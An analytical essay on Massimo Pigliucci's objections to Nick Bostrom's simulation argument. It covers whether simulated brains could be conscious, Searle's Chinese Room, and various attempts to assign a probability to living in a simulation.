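# Massimo Pigliucci's objections to Nick Bostrom's simulation argument

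## Bostrom's argument and where Pigliucci responds to it

Nick Bostrom (2003) presented the simulation argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations at our level reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations choose to simulate people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Massimo Pigliucci, a biologist and philosopher at the City College of New York, thinks the argument is clever but rejects it. He doubts that a computer program could be conscious, or that anyone can estimate how often civilizations survive or what they would do with their computers.

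Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" if it has acquired most of the technology that physical laws and available matter and energy allow. He uses "ancestor-simulation" to mean a simulation of a civilization's own past that is detailed enough to include the minds of the people who lived in it.

### The assumption about minds

Bostrom begins by assuming substrate independence, the idea that a mind can exist in any material, including computer chips, that carries out the right computations. He borrows this assumption from the philosophy of mind and does not defend it. It is related to two better-known views. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of computation, so the mind relates to the brain roughly as software does to hardware.

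Bostrom assumes only a weak form of substrate independence. He asks the reader to grant that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance down to the individual synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. He accepts that chemicals smaller than a synapse also affect thought, but assumes that they affect experience only through the brain's computational activity. He does not claim that substrate independence is a necessary truth, only that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious. Nor does he claim that a program would be conscious merely because it behaved like a human being and passed every test of conversation. He admits that his assumption is "not entirely uncontroversial" and takes it as given.

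That admission matters a great deal because if simulated brains have no experiences, we could not be simulated people, even if a posthuman civilization covered whole planets with computers.

### Computing power to spare

The next step is an estimate of what simulating people would cost. For a computer with the mass of a large planet, Bostrom uses a figure of 10⁴² operations per second, which presupposes only design principles already understood. For a single human brain he has estimates from about 10¹⁴ operations per second, scaled up from a well-understood piece of tissue in the retina, to 10¹⁷, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. He then multiplies: 100 billion humans, 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, times the rate for one brain. He puts the mental history of humankind at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, which a single planetary computer could get through in a millionth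 of a second. (His factors actually multiply to about ten times more than he states. The computer would then need some fifteen millionths of a second at the upper end, and the argument is none the worse for it.)

These sums leave out the world around the brains. Bostrom concedes that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics, but he thinks the simulators would need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. They could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the same answer to recent astrophysical objections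 that assume a fully detailed universe.

One objection to the argument is that if we live in a simulation, our physics may describe only the simulated world, in which case we know nothing about the computers outside it. Bostrom replies that his three-way conclusion holds whether or not we live in a simulation. If we do not, our evidence about computing is as good as it looks, and the argument holds. If we do, then one of his three alternatives is already true.

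### Counting simulated and unsimulated people

With computing power that cheap, the question becomes how many simulated people there are for each unsimulated one. Bostrom's formula uses four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations with an interest in running ancestor-simulations (or with at least some members who have the interest and the means).
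- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

The paper gives the formula with little explanation, but David Chalmers, in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, reconstructs the thinking behind it. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. These are the unsimulated people. Each civilization also produces, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I ancestor-simulations, and each of those contains H people again. Divide the simulated people by the total, and H cancels:

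f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.01), that one posthuman civilization in a hundred is interested in simulating its ancestors (f_I = 0.01), and that each interested civilization runs a million simulations (N_I = 1,000,000). The product is 100, and f_sim is 100/101, so about 99% of people live in simulations even though both fractions are small. With N_I this large, f_sim is low only if one of the fractions is tiny. If f_I were one in a hundred million, with the other numbers unchanged, the product would be 0.0001 and hardly anyone would live in a simulation.

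The three alternatives follow from this. For f_sim to stay at 90% or below, the product f_P × f_I × N_I cannot exceed 9. With N_I at a million, that means f_P × f_I is at most nine in a million, so at least one of the two fractions must be 0.3% or lower. Bostrom thinks N_I would be vastly larger than a million, which pushes the ceiling lower still. So at least one of these holds:

1. f_P ≈ 0. Almost no civilization at our level becomes posthuman.
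2. f_I ≈ 0. Almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim ≈ 1. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom thinks the most likely cause of a near-zero f_P is extinction through some powerful and dangerous technology, though a civilization might also collapse, or stay near our level for a long time before dying out. For f_I to be near zero, practically every advanced civilization would have to avoid running simulations, because even a few rich eccentrics could run a great many. These civilizations might all come to think it wrong to create people who will suffer, but they would also all have to be able to stop members who disagreed. Or posthumans might lose the desire to run simulations because they have easier ways to get pleasure and nothing left to learn from us.

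Chalmers is broadly sympathetic to the argument, but he thinks its count leaves some things out. Many simulations might cover only a town rather than a whole history, and people in the distant past may not have had experiences much like ours. He thinks correcting for these would shift the figures by a couple of orders of magnitude, which would not change the conclusion if N_I is large enough. A more serious gap is that posthumans might also create great numbers of *unsimulated* beings with human-type experiences, such as robots, or biological humans re-enacting history on other planets. If those outnumbered the simulated people, f_sim would not be close to 1 even if there were many simulations. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to argue that simulated people would take fewer resources to make, but this is an extra premise that is not in the formula.

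### From the count to a credence

So far the argument concerns only the fraction of people who live in simulations. To get from that fraction to what any one of us should believe, Bostrom needs a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities you have no reason to tell apart should get equal credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability). He deliberately uses a weak version, which says that if you knew that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you had no information about which group you belong to, your credence that you live in one should be x.

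Bostrom illustrates his rule with an example from genetics. If 30% of the population carries a stretch of DNA with no detectable effect on body or mind, you should be 30% confident that you carry it until you take a test, however much you differ from the people who do. He adds that if nearly everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, nearly everyone wins. The rule applies only to the question of which observer you are. It does not require dividing belief equally among rival theories of the world when evidence is lacking, which is what creates paradoxes for broader principles of indifference.

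Some philosophers reject even the weak version. Brian Weatherson raised the possibility that a person who really sees a table has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even if their experiences feel alike. Chalmers replies that if you know nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms, you should be 90% confident that the one in front of you is a hologram, even if it happens to be real. That seems a good reply. Pigliucci does not contest this step when he retells the argument.

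### The argument and the hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The simulation argument alone does not lead to that conclusion, but people easily confuse the two because the most startling of the argument's three alternatives gets nearly all the attention. Someone who is sure that humanity will destroy itself can accept every step of Bostrom's reasoning and still reject the hypothesis. But no one who accepts the reasoning can consistently expect our descendants to run large numbers of ancestor-simulations and remain confident that we are not in one.

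Bostrom calls the argument "basically sound" and assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability". He generally declines to give a number, partly because it would suggest a precision he does not have. He reports that people who hear the argument often find it obvious which alternative is true but disagree about which one, and he thinks many of them are overconfident. In 2003 he was a little more definite and thought it sensible to divide one's credence "roughly evenly" among the three alternatives. An even split gives the simulation hypothesis about one chance in three, which is high for so strange a claim but still makes it more likely false than true. The split is Bostrom's judgment and does not follow from his formula. His weak indifference rule does not support it either, because that rule concerns which observer you are, while the three alternatives are competing accounts of the world.

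In the VICE interview *Whoa, Dude, We're Not Inside a Computer Right Now!*, Pigliucci retold the argument and wrongly said that Bostrom concludes "it's likely we are inside someone else's simulation". He also traced the idea back to idealism, the doctrine that reality is the manifestation of a mind, and named George Berkeley, who held that the mind was God's. He later classed such speculation with the radical skepticism Descartes made famous, an unproductive position that nobody can refute.

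The comparison has some merit as a description of the hypothesis, but it fits the argument badly. Bostrom points out that he starts from the ordinary scientific picture of the world, not from a doubt that others must remove. He then adds premises about future technology and reasons to a conclusion about what that world contains. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to find a faulty premise, and Pigliucci suggests a candidate.

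### Where Pigliucci discusses the subject

Pigliucci holds doctorates in genetics, botany and philosophy of science, and was a professor of ecology and evolution at Stony Brook University before he taught philosophy in New York. He seems never to have written a paper on the simulation argument, so readers have to piece together his view from two conversations and some related work.

Both conversations took place in 2012, the earlier one on *Rationally Speaking*, the podcast Pigliucci hosted with Julia Galef. That April he published a four-post series on his blog by the philosopher David Kyle Johnson, beginning with *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I* (Johnson, 2012). Johnson was then the guest on episode 59, *Live at NECSS* (Rationally Speaking, 2012), which the hosts recorded live at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism and released on 25 April.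 They discussed an argument that the probability that we live in a simulation is roughly 20%, and what would follow for religion.

Pigliucci was responding to a "recently" published VICE interview with Rich Terrile, a NASA scientist who thinks it very likely that we live in a simulation. The interview probably dates from the autumn of the same year. It was out by 8 September 2012, when The Verge's *Our universe and the futuristic super computers that created it* drew attention to it.

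Over the next two years, Pigliucci wrote about the premise about minds, not about Bostrom. On 29 July 2013, in *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories*, Pigliucci (2013) argued that the computational theory of mind leaves out meaning. A week later, in an essay on computation and the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what step-by-step calculation can achieve, Pigliucci (2013) denied that the thesis shows a computer could simulate a brain. Neither essay mentions the simulation argument. That October he discussed the computational theory again with the philosopher Gerard O'Brien in *The computational theory of mind* (2013), episode 95 of the podcast Rationally Speaking. In a 2014 book chapter, he replied to Chalmers on mind uploading, which means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The book's editors, Russell Blackford and Damien Broderick,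 had invited him as what he called the "token skeptic" of the volume.

Pigliucci appears to have published nothing on the simulation hypothesis since 2012. His newsletter and recent books are mostly about Stoicism and other ancient philosophy. A long interview, *Prof. Massimo Pigliucci* (Socrates, 2020), covered consciousness, uploading and the technological singularity, but its listed topics do not include the simulation hypothesis. His direct remarks on Bostrom are therefore about fourteen years old. They include a comment to VICE that the "strong" program in artificial intelligence, the attempt to create a real mind by writing the right software, had "pretty much come to a halt". Few people would now describe the field that way, although whether any software is conscious remains an open question.

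Pigliucci's main target is substrate independence. He told VICE that Bostrom accepts a "strong version" of the computational theory of mind. Bostrom expressly disclaims that version, but Pigliucci also rejects the weaker assumption Bostrom does make. He sides with John Searle's biological naturalism, the view that consciousness is a biological process caused by the physical workings of the brain. If that rules out conscious programs, no simulation contains conscious beings, so N_I is zero and f_sim is zero whatever the values of f_P and f_I. All three of Bostrom's alternatives could then be false. For this reason Chalmers, who does not share Pigliucci's view of the mind, thinks the impossibility of conscious simulations should be one of the alternatives in the conclusion instead of being excluded by an assumption.

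Pigliucci also objects that nobody has the evidence to assign values to the fractions f_P and f_I. The three-way conclusion does not require a particular value for either, so this objection bears on how much credence someone who accepts the argument should give the simulation hypothesis.

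## Would a simulated brain be conscious?

Pigliucci's main objection is that a computer simulation of a brain, however accurate, would have no experiences. He told VICE that the theory of mind behind Bostrom's argument is "far from established". He acknowledged, though, that many neuroscientists and philosophers accept some version of it and that Searle's view, which he shares, is a minority one.

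He never set the objection out formally, but his remarks add up to something like this:

1. Consciousness is a biological activity, like breathing, and probably depends on particular physical processes in the brain as well as on how the brain is organized.
2. A computer that simulates a brain reproduces the organization without those physical processes.
3. So a simulated brain would probably not be conscious.
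4. We are conscious.
5. So we are probably not simulated brains.

Pigliucci says only that the mind is "likely tied" to specific biological materials. He says that there is nothing mystical about consciousness and that he is not sure artificial consciousness is impossible. Since evolution produced us by natural means, he sees no reason in principle why people could not copy enough of the process to build an intelligence, perhaps one smarter than we are. But he doesn't think that running the right program would be enough.

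### Photosynthesis and arithmetic

Pigliucci likes to compare consciousness with photosynthesis, as he did repeatedly in a 2010 debate on the technological singularity with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) contains the debate. Biologists understand photosynthesis well, both as chemistry and as a series of logical steps, and a programmer can simulate every reaction in it. But the simulation will never produce sugar, because making sugar takes actual chemicals. Searle used to make the same point with simulated fires and storms, which do no real damage.

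Yudkowsky replied that thinking is more like arithmetic. We care whether sugar is real because we want the physical substance, but a sum has the same answer whether a person or a program works it out. The blogger Disagreeable Me, who often argued with Pigliucci in the comments on his essays, developed this reply. On this view, the brain's job is to process information and control the body, and information is not a physical substance. A novel is the same novel in paperback or as an audiobook, and a simulated calculator still adds. A simulation would not release hormones and other chemicals as the brain does, but an electronic replacement could play the same role in processing information.

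The comparison with arithmetic works well for intelligence, since a program that plans a route produces a real plan. But Yudkowsky was largely defending a claim about intelligence, while Pigliucci kept returning to consciousness, and Bostrom's argument requires simulated brains to be conscious. Applied to consciousness, the comparison is circular. If consciousness is a kind of computation, a simulated brain is conscious, but Yudkowsky and Pigliucci disagree about that premise.

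The photosynthesis comparison has the same defect. It shows that simulation cannot reproduce some things, but gives no reason to think that consciousness is one of them. Pigliucci would have to say which physical process produces consciousness and why nothing in a computer could take its place. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) makes a similar complaint about biological naturalists in general. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, he says it is not always clear what property animals have that computers lack, or why it matters. But Yudkowsky and Disagreeable Me would also have to show that an account of the brain's information processing leaves out nothing about consciousness.

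Disagreeable Me offered an evolutionary reason to think that consciousness comes with the brain's processing. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if a brain could do all the same things without being conscious, it would be odd for evolution to have produced consciousness. The argument has some force, but evolution also produces side effects. Brains might be conscious because of how living cells work, even if a chip could do the same job without being conscious.

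### What the Chinese Room shows

Pigliucci takes his argument against conscious programs from Searle. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers good enough to convince them that someone inside speaks Chinese. The person understands none of it. A computer running the same program has nothing that the person lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. In his July 2013 essay, Pigliucci drew the lesson that you cannot get semantics (what symbols mean) from syntax (rules for manipulating them).

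According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the best-known reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and the system as a whole understands. Another reply, closer to Bostrom's case, is that a program simulating a whole brain, neuron by neuron, would understand Chinese.

Ned Block had already described something similar in 1978. He imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire when someone is in pain. It is hard to believe that the country itself would then be in pain, beyond anything its citizens felt. But intuition may be a poor guide here. A reader of Pigliucci's essay suggested imagining a room full of unconscious single-celled organisms that pass electrical impulses to one another. That is roughly what a brain is, even though the organisms don't look as if they could understand Chinese either.

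Understanding also differs from experience. In *Three and a half thought experiments in philosophy of mind* (2013), Pigliucci explained that by consciousness he meant awareness based on understanding, not just the awareness an animal has when it feels pain. A program might lack the first kind of awareness and still have the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism of Searle, who began with a claim about understanding and later restated it as a claim about consciousness, which his original argument does not directly support. So the Chinese Room does not by itself show that simulated people would feel nothing.

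The July essay has another weakness as an answer to Bostrom. Pigliucci attacked the view that reasoning consists of manipulating symbols according to rules, and he quoted Jerry Fodor, one of its founders, who thought it was far from the whole story of how the mind works. Bostrom can agree with Fodor, because a simulation at the level of synapses would calculate what each nerve cell does next, and its programmers would not need a theory of reasoning.

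Pigliucci also cited, as evidence for Searle, the "failure" of strong AI since 1980 and the trouble that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, had with questions that depend on cultural knowledge. Language models now answer such questions routinely, but that does not prove that they are conscious. Pigliucci expected a computer to pass Turing's test one day by conversing like a human, but said that this would show only that a machine can simulate our outward behavior. If so, a machine's failure to converse like a human is also only weak evidence that it isn't conscious.

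### Two meanings of "computable"

Pigliucci told VICE that people who call the mind "computable" are equivocating. In a broad sense nearly everything is computable, including rocks, planets and stars, because a computer can calculate how such things will behave. But running the calculation does not produce a star, and the claim that a computer could have a mind requires the calculation to produce an actual mind.

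This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that a simulated brain must be conscious because the laws of physics are computable, but Bostrom treats the link between computation and experience as a separate assumption.

In his August 2013 essay, Pigliucci made a related complaint about the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis concerns Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. It holds that if a person could in principle calculate something by following step-by-step instructions, with no insight and with unlimited time and paper, then a Turing machine could calculate it too. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because the idea of following instructions mechanically is informal. Alan Turing did prove that a single "universal" machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can. Pigliucci's essay conflates the thesis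 with this theorem.

Pigliucci's main point is right, though. The Church-Turing thesis does not imply that a Turing machine can simulate every physical object, or brains in particular. Drawing on the philosopher Jack Copeland, Pigliucci showed that several well-known philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland, had credited Turing with establishing much more than he had.

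Disagreeable Me replied that there is good reason to think a computer could simulate a brain anyway. Physicists have not found any law that a computer cannot approximate as closely as they like, and the hypothetical machines that could compute things a Turing machine cannot would need something like infinite memory or time. That also seems right, and Pigliucci had told VICE something similar the year before.

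But none of this settles whether computation is enough for consciousness. If no digital computer can simulate a brain, Bostrom's claims about future technology face a problem whether or not computation is enough for consciousness. A computer that could simulate a brain could calculate what the brain would do, including what the person would say about being conscious, but we would still not know whether the computer felt anything.

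The August essay also raises a problem for the view that consciousness is computation, which has to explain what makes it true that an object is carrying out one computation and not another. If that depends only on how an observer describes the object, a bucket of water could count as running any program, including one for a human mind. Pigliucci sees no good reason to believe this about buckets, but he thinks that such a loose notion of computation would make the computational theory of mind empty. A defender of the theory can answer that an object runs a program only if its parts affect one another in the right pattern and would still do so if the inputs changed, and that an observer's description cannot make this true of water.

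### Which physical processes might matter

Pigliucci never specified what a computer would be missing, but Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, offers a suggestion in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), drawing on Bruno van Swinderen's research on fly brains. Neurons send sharp electrical spikes to one another, but there are also slower oscillations across large parts of the brain, as ions move back and forth through cell membranes without setting off a spike. These oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes also alter the oscillations. Exact timing matters because a neuron that fires slightly later may contribute to the activity of a different group of cells.

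Godfrey-Smith thinks felt experience may depend on this whole physical process. A programmer could store numbers for the oscillations in a computer's memory and update them very quickly, but Godfrey-Smith says this would only represent the process, and a conscious system would need a real version of it. He calls this a bet and concedes that he cannot disprove substrate independence, but he argues that people who believe in it have not given good reasons.

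Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers both parts of this objection. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a tiny fraction of a second later than it did. A simulation therefore needs to match the timing only as closely as the noise allows. It has to behave as some human being might have, not duplicate an actual person. Chalmers also points out that a running computer is a physical system whose parts affect one another. If those parts oscillate in the same pattern as the neurons, the pattern physically occurs in the computer rather than only being described.

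Chalmers seems right about the timing, and his point about real patterns undermines the simple contrast between a physical brain and an abstract program. But the pattern exists in the computer only at a certain level of abstraction, and he agrees that the remaining dispute is over which level matters. At a lower level the computer differs from a brain, since transistors do not move ions through membranes. Chalmers thinks this difference is unlikely to matter, partly because of what he expects would happen if surgeons gradually replaced someone's neurons, while Godfrey-Smith thinks it may be decisive. Chalmers accepts that biological views are "serious possibilities".

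Specialists remain divided. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a biological view and argues that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the current path but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, by contrast, cites a team of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers who concluded in 2023 that many mainstream scientific theories imply no obvious technological barrier to conscious AI. Pigliucci's position is respectable, but he has not shown that it is correct.

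### What happens to Bostrom's count

Suppose half of all civilizations at our level become posthuman, and half of those each run a million detailed simulations of their own past. Bostrom's formula then gives 250,000 simulated populations for every unsimulated one. If simulated people have no experiences, the 250,000 becomes zero and all three of his propositions are false, because many civilizations survive, many of those want to simulate their ancestors, and nobody with experiences like ours is simulated.

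Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, reach much the same conclusion with a different argument. They cite evidence that the brain is an analog device, which works through continuously varying physical quantities rather than ones and zeros. In a mercury thermometer the metal expands as it warms, whereas a digital simulation of the thermometer only calculates a number for the expansion. They combine this with panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is a basic feature of matter, as mass and charge are. If that is true, a digital simulation might imitate a brain's behavior without using the features of matter that make experience possible. Building an analog simulator that did use them might amount to building a brain. Summers and Arvan argue only that panpsychism is a serious enough possibility that Bostrom cannot take substrate independence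 for granted.

The argument assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious, which Pigliucci called a "fundamental flaw." The assumption is disputed, but it is not an error in the reasoning, and Bostrom never hid it. In December 2001, before the paper came out, a reader on an internet mailing list remarked that the argument seemed to presuppose a materialist view of consciousness and ought to say so. In a reply that Yudkowsky (2001) quoted on the list, Bostrom agreed and said that he did not argue for the assumption. He still makes little effort to defend it. None of the nineteen questions in his 2025 FAQ is about whether a simulated brain would be conscious.

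### Biological brains in a simulated world

Pigliucci's objection applies only to people who are entirely software. Chalmers distinguishes these "pure sims" from "biosims", biological creatures connected to a simulated world, as in the film *The Matrix*. Since a biosim has a living brain, a biological naturalist has no reason to doubt that it is conscious. Even if Pigliucci is right about pure sims, he could therefore be living in a simulation as a biosim.

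It is much harder to argue that we are probably living brains connected to a simulation. Bostrom's argument relies on the enormous number of minds that a computer could run with few resources, and Chalmers agrees that it mainly supports the idea that we are pure sims, whose brains are simulated too. Godfrey-Smith thinks living brains need too much food and upkeep to be kept in large numbers. He notes that the machines in *The Matrix* farm human beings for electricity, which makes no sense because the humans would use more energy than they supplied. He also suspects that a hot shower or a skateboard crash would be hard to fake for a real brain, but Chalmers expects that an advanced simulator could do it.

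A civilization with whole planets at its disposal may have the resources to make many biosims, so a good deal depends on whether it would want to. Summers and Arvan argue that people who enter virtual worlds mostly want adventure or magic, not a lifetime of ordinary work and illness. They also expect that a civilization wise enough to survive would not want to imprison vast numbers of people in a world like ours. These are guesses about what beings very unlike us would want. Still, if only biosims can be conscious, anyone who argues that we are probably simulated has to explain why a civilization would make so many of them.

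### Is our own consciousness evidence?

If Pigliucci is right that brains can be conscious and computers cannot, then our being conscious shows that we are not pure sims. Barta (2024), in *Zombies in the Basement?*, argues that consciousness is no evidence either way. Barta notes that brains and computers might both be capable of consciousness, or that only silicon might be. If only silicon can be conscious, we must be simulations who are mistaken in thinking that we are made of carbon. Barta also suggests that consciousness might arise only where a simulation meets the world that runs it. Since all of these views are plausible and none has been proved, Barta concludes that they should not change how confident we are about whether we are simulated.

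Part of this is a problem for Pigliucci. When neuroscientists find that consciousness goes along with activity in living neurons, they are studying the neurons of this world, and simulated scientists would find the same in theirs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are not living in a simulation* similarly argued that if our universe is simulated, what we have learned about brains may not hold outside it. So it would be circular to use the evidence that consciousness depends on living cells to show that our own cells are not simulated.

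But the possibilities Barta raises cancel out only if those that favor a simulation are about as likely as those that count against one, and they could all be plausible without being equally likely. Godfrey-Smith identifies a process in living brains that might matter for consciousness, while Barta gives no comparable reason why silicon would be conscious and carbon would not. Even if the possibilities did cancel out, the objection to Bostrom's argument would remain, because his three-way conclusion depends on simulated brains being conscious, and Barta leaves that undecided.

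## Can the probabilities be estimated, or the hypothesis tested?

Even if programs can be conscious, nobody can estimate the probability of the simulation hypothesis without some idea of how many civilizations survive and what they do with their computers. The April 2012 episode of Rationally Speaking included a doubt about each.

We know of only one technological civilization, our own, and it hasn't ended, so we have no completed case from which to estimate how long such civilizations last. We also have only ourselves as an example when we guess what an advanced civilization would want. These doubts are probably Pigliucci's, but the episode's automatic transcript has no speaker labels.

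The speaker compared the problem with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Any estimate of how many civilizations we might hear from depends on how long they keep transmitting. If they typically transmit for a million years rather than a century, ten thousand times as many will be transmitting at any given moment. Our own civilization has been transmitting for little more than a century, but that sets no upper limit on how long a civilization can transmit. The speaker called both points caveats and did not think they defeated Bostrom's argument.

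That seems right. The doubts concern f_P (survival) and f_I (motives) in Bostrom's formula, and his three-way conclusion stands whatever their values. Even estimating the fraction of people who are simulated requires only rough values. If each interested civilization runs a million simulations and f_I is 1%, raising f_P from 1% to 90% increases that fraction only from about 99% to 99.99%. The estimate depends mainly on whether f_P or f_I is close to zero, and a single unfinished case gives us very little evidence about that.

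In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers says your credence that you are simulated should equal the fraction of people like you whom you expect to be simulated, averaged over all the possibilities you take seriously. If you think there is a one-in-five chance that nearly everyone is simulated and a four-in-five chance that nearly no one is, your credence should be about 20%. The doubts on the podcast are about the one-in-five estimate. Chalmers also mentions the possibility that ours is the only humanlike civilization in the galaxy and happens never to create simulated people. Only one civilization would then have to die out or lose interest, which he finds more plausible than a rule that applies to all civilizations.

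*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, tries to infer civilizations' motives without a sample of civilizations. A civilization that creates simulated people should expect some of them to create simulations of their own, which may in turn contain further simulations. All these layers ultimately run on the same finite computers. A new layer might overload them, or someone at a deeper level might shut down a simulation that was using too much power. So any civilization that cannot rule out being simulated has a selfish reason not to run simulations, whatever its tastes. This makes a low f_I more believable, but nearly every civilization would have to be that cautious. The reasoning is also unstable, as the philosopher Preston Greene had noticed. If civilizations hold back, few of them are simulated, so they have less reason to hold back.

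### Where the 20% comes from

Johnson had explained the podcast's figure of roughly 20% on Pigliucci's blog earlier that month. He asked whether we will ever create a simulated world, and listed five possible answers:

1. We will.
2. The technology will prove to be beyond us.
3. We will decide that it would be wrong.
4. We will lose interest.
5. We will destroy ourselves first.

Johnson thinks we know too little to prefer any of these, so he gives each a probability of 20%. He expects that if we create one simulated world, we will create a great many, and that in that case we are almost certainly living in one. He concludes that the probability we live in a simulation is also 20%.

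The last step gives only a minimum, because we might be simulated and still never create a simulation. Bostrom thinks most simulated civilizations may never create one, since their simulators could stop them from using too much computing power. The equal split is a bigger problem.

A reader, Jeffrey, objected that you can get any answer by changing the list of outcomes. Instead of "we destroy ourselves", you could list "we kill all but ten people", "we kill all but eleven", and so on, and the share of probability left for "we will" shrinks each time. Johnson replied that his five outcomes cover every possibility and that the extra ones fall under the fifth. He added that he had no motive to add outcomes, since doing so would weaken his own case. Another reader complained that Johnson was confusing degrees of belief with the frequencies of real events. Johnson answered that he was talking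 only about degrees of belief, and that when you know nothing about the options you should treat them as equally likely.

Johnson is right that you can have a degree of belief without knowing any frequencies. But his reply to Jeffrey doesn't work, because many different lists cover every possibility. The shortest is "we will" and "we won't", which gives each a 50% probability.

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, does something very similar. He merges Bostrom's first two propositions, because both lead to a world without simulations. He then gives the merged hypothesis the same prior probability as the alternative, that civilizations do run simulations. If they do, and there are N simulated worlds and one real one, the probability that we are in a simulated one is N/(N + 1). The overall probability is half of that, which is 49.95% for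 a thousand simulated worlds and never quite reaches 50%. Kipping finds that taking into account that we have not created any simulations ourselves makes little difference.

On the same evidence, the simulation hypothesis has a probability of almost 50% with Kipping's two outcomes, 33% with Bostrom's three, and 20% with Johnson's five. Kipping is right that counting simulated worlds cannot make the hypothesis nearly certain when there may be none. But his figure depends on how he divided the possibilities just as much as Johnson's does.

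Johnson attributed the 20% to Bostrom, who did use the figure. In a New York Times column, *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, Tierney (2007) quotes Bostrom as putting the chance that we live in a simulation at 20%, but calling this "my gut feeling, and it's nothing more than that". The derivation from five equally likely outcomes appears to be Johnson's.

### Allowing for doubt about consciousness

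Johnson's five outcomes don't include the possibility that simulated people would have no experiences. He said that allowing for this might reduce the probability to 10% or 5%. The simplest way to allow for it is to multiply the 20% by your credence in substrate independence, which gives 10% if that credence is 0.5 and 2% if it is 0.1. (This ignores biosims, which have living brains.) Pigliucci never gave a figure, but his credence would presumably be nearer 0.1.

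In a comment under the same post, Johnson instead added the impossibility of conscious programs to his list as a sixth outcome, which he said lowers the probability only to 16%. This gives Pigliucci's main objection the same probability as our losing interest in simulations. Multiplying is better because readers can use whatever credence they think the arguments about consciousness deserve, but it doesn't fix the problems with the 20% figure.

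Johnson did not need an exact figure, because he was trying to show that the simulation hypothesis is more likely than other strange possibilities, such as that we are dreaming or that an evil demon is deceiving us.

### Schwarz's low starting probability

The doubts raised on the podcast are a reason not to assign the simulation hypothesis a probability. In his 2026 blog post *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks we can go further and should give it a very low one. He is willing to assume that programs can be conscious.

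Schwarz starts with how probable the hypothesis is before we look at any evidence. Nobody should take seriously the possibility that the whole world will turn into plum jam tomorrow, even though nothing we have observed rules it out. The same goes for the idea that you are Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating your present life. If simulated people are mistaken about having bodies and sitting at tables, the simulation hypothesis belongs in the same category. Chalmers argues that they are not mistaken, because a table in a simulation is a real table made of bits. Schwarz isn't convinced, but says that even if Chalmers is right, the hypothesis adds an unseen layer of reality, and we should not add one without need.

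He then argues that our experiences are more likely if we are not simulated. He thinks most programs that could generate a person's experiences would produce something more fragmented and chaotic than ordinary life. The obvious reply is that simulators would want coherent simulations. Schwarz asks how anyone could know that, since the computer might have come about by chance, with nobody running it, and if there are simulators, we have no prior knowledge of what they want.

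Schwarz takes the podcast's doubt about motives further. The speaker worried about generalizing from one civilization to others, while Schwarz denies that we can assume anything in advance about the beings who might be simulating us. Bostrom partly agrees, saying it is unclear how we could estimate the probability that our simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. But his argument concerns ancestor-simulations, whose makers would want them to resemble their own past. He bases it on what civilizations like ours might do later, so evidence about human interests has some bearing on it, even if that evidence is limited.

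Schwarz also rejects Bostrom's indifference step, the move from "most people with experiences like mine are simulated" to "I am probably simulated". He compares it with an argument about Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from random movements of matter, with false memories. Suppose physics implies that most beings with your experiences are Boltzmann brains. By the indifference step, you are probably one too. But the same physics includes the claim that you live on a planet orbiting a star, which would be false if you were a Boltzmann brain, so you can't consistently trust the physics and accept the conclusion you drew from it. Schwarz thinks we should keep the physics and give up indifference, and he says the same about simulations.

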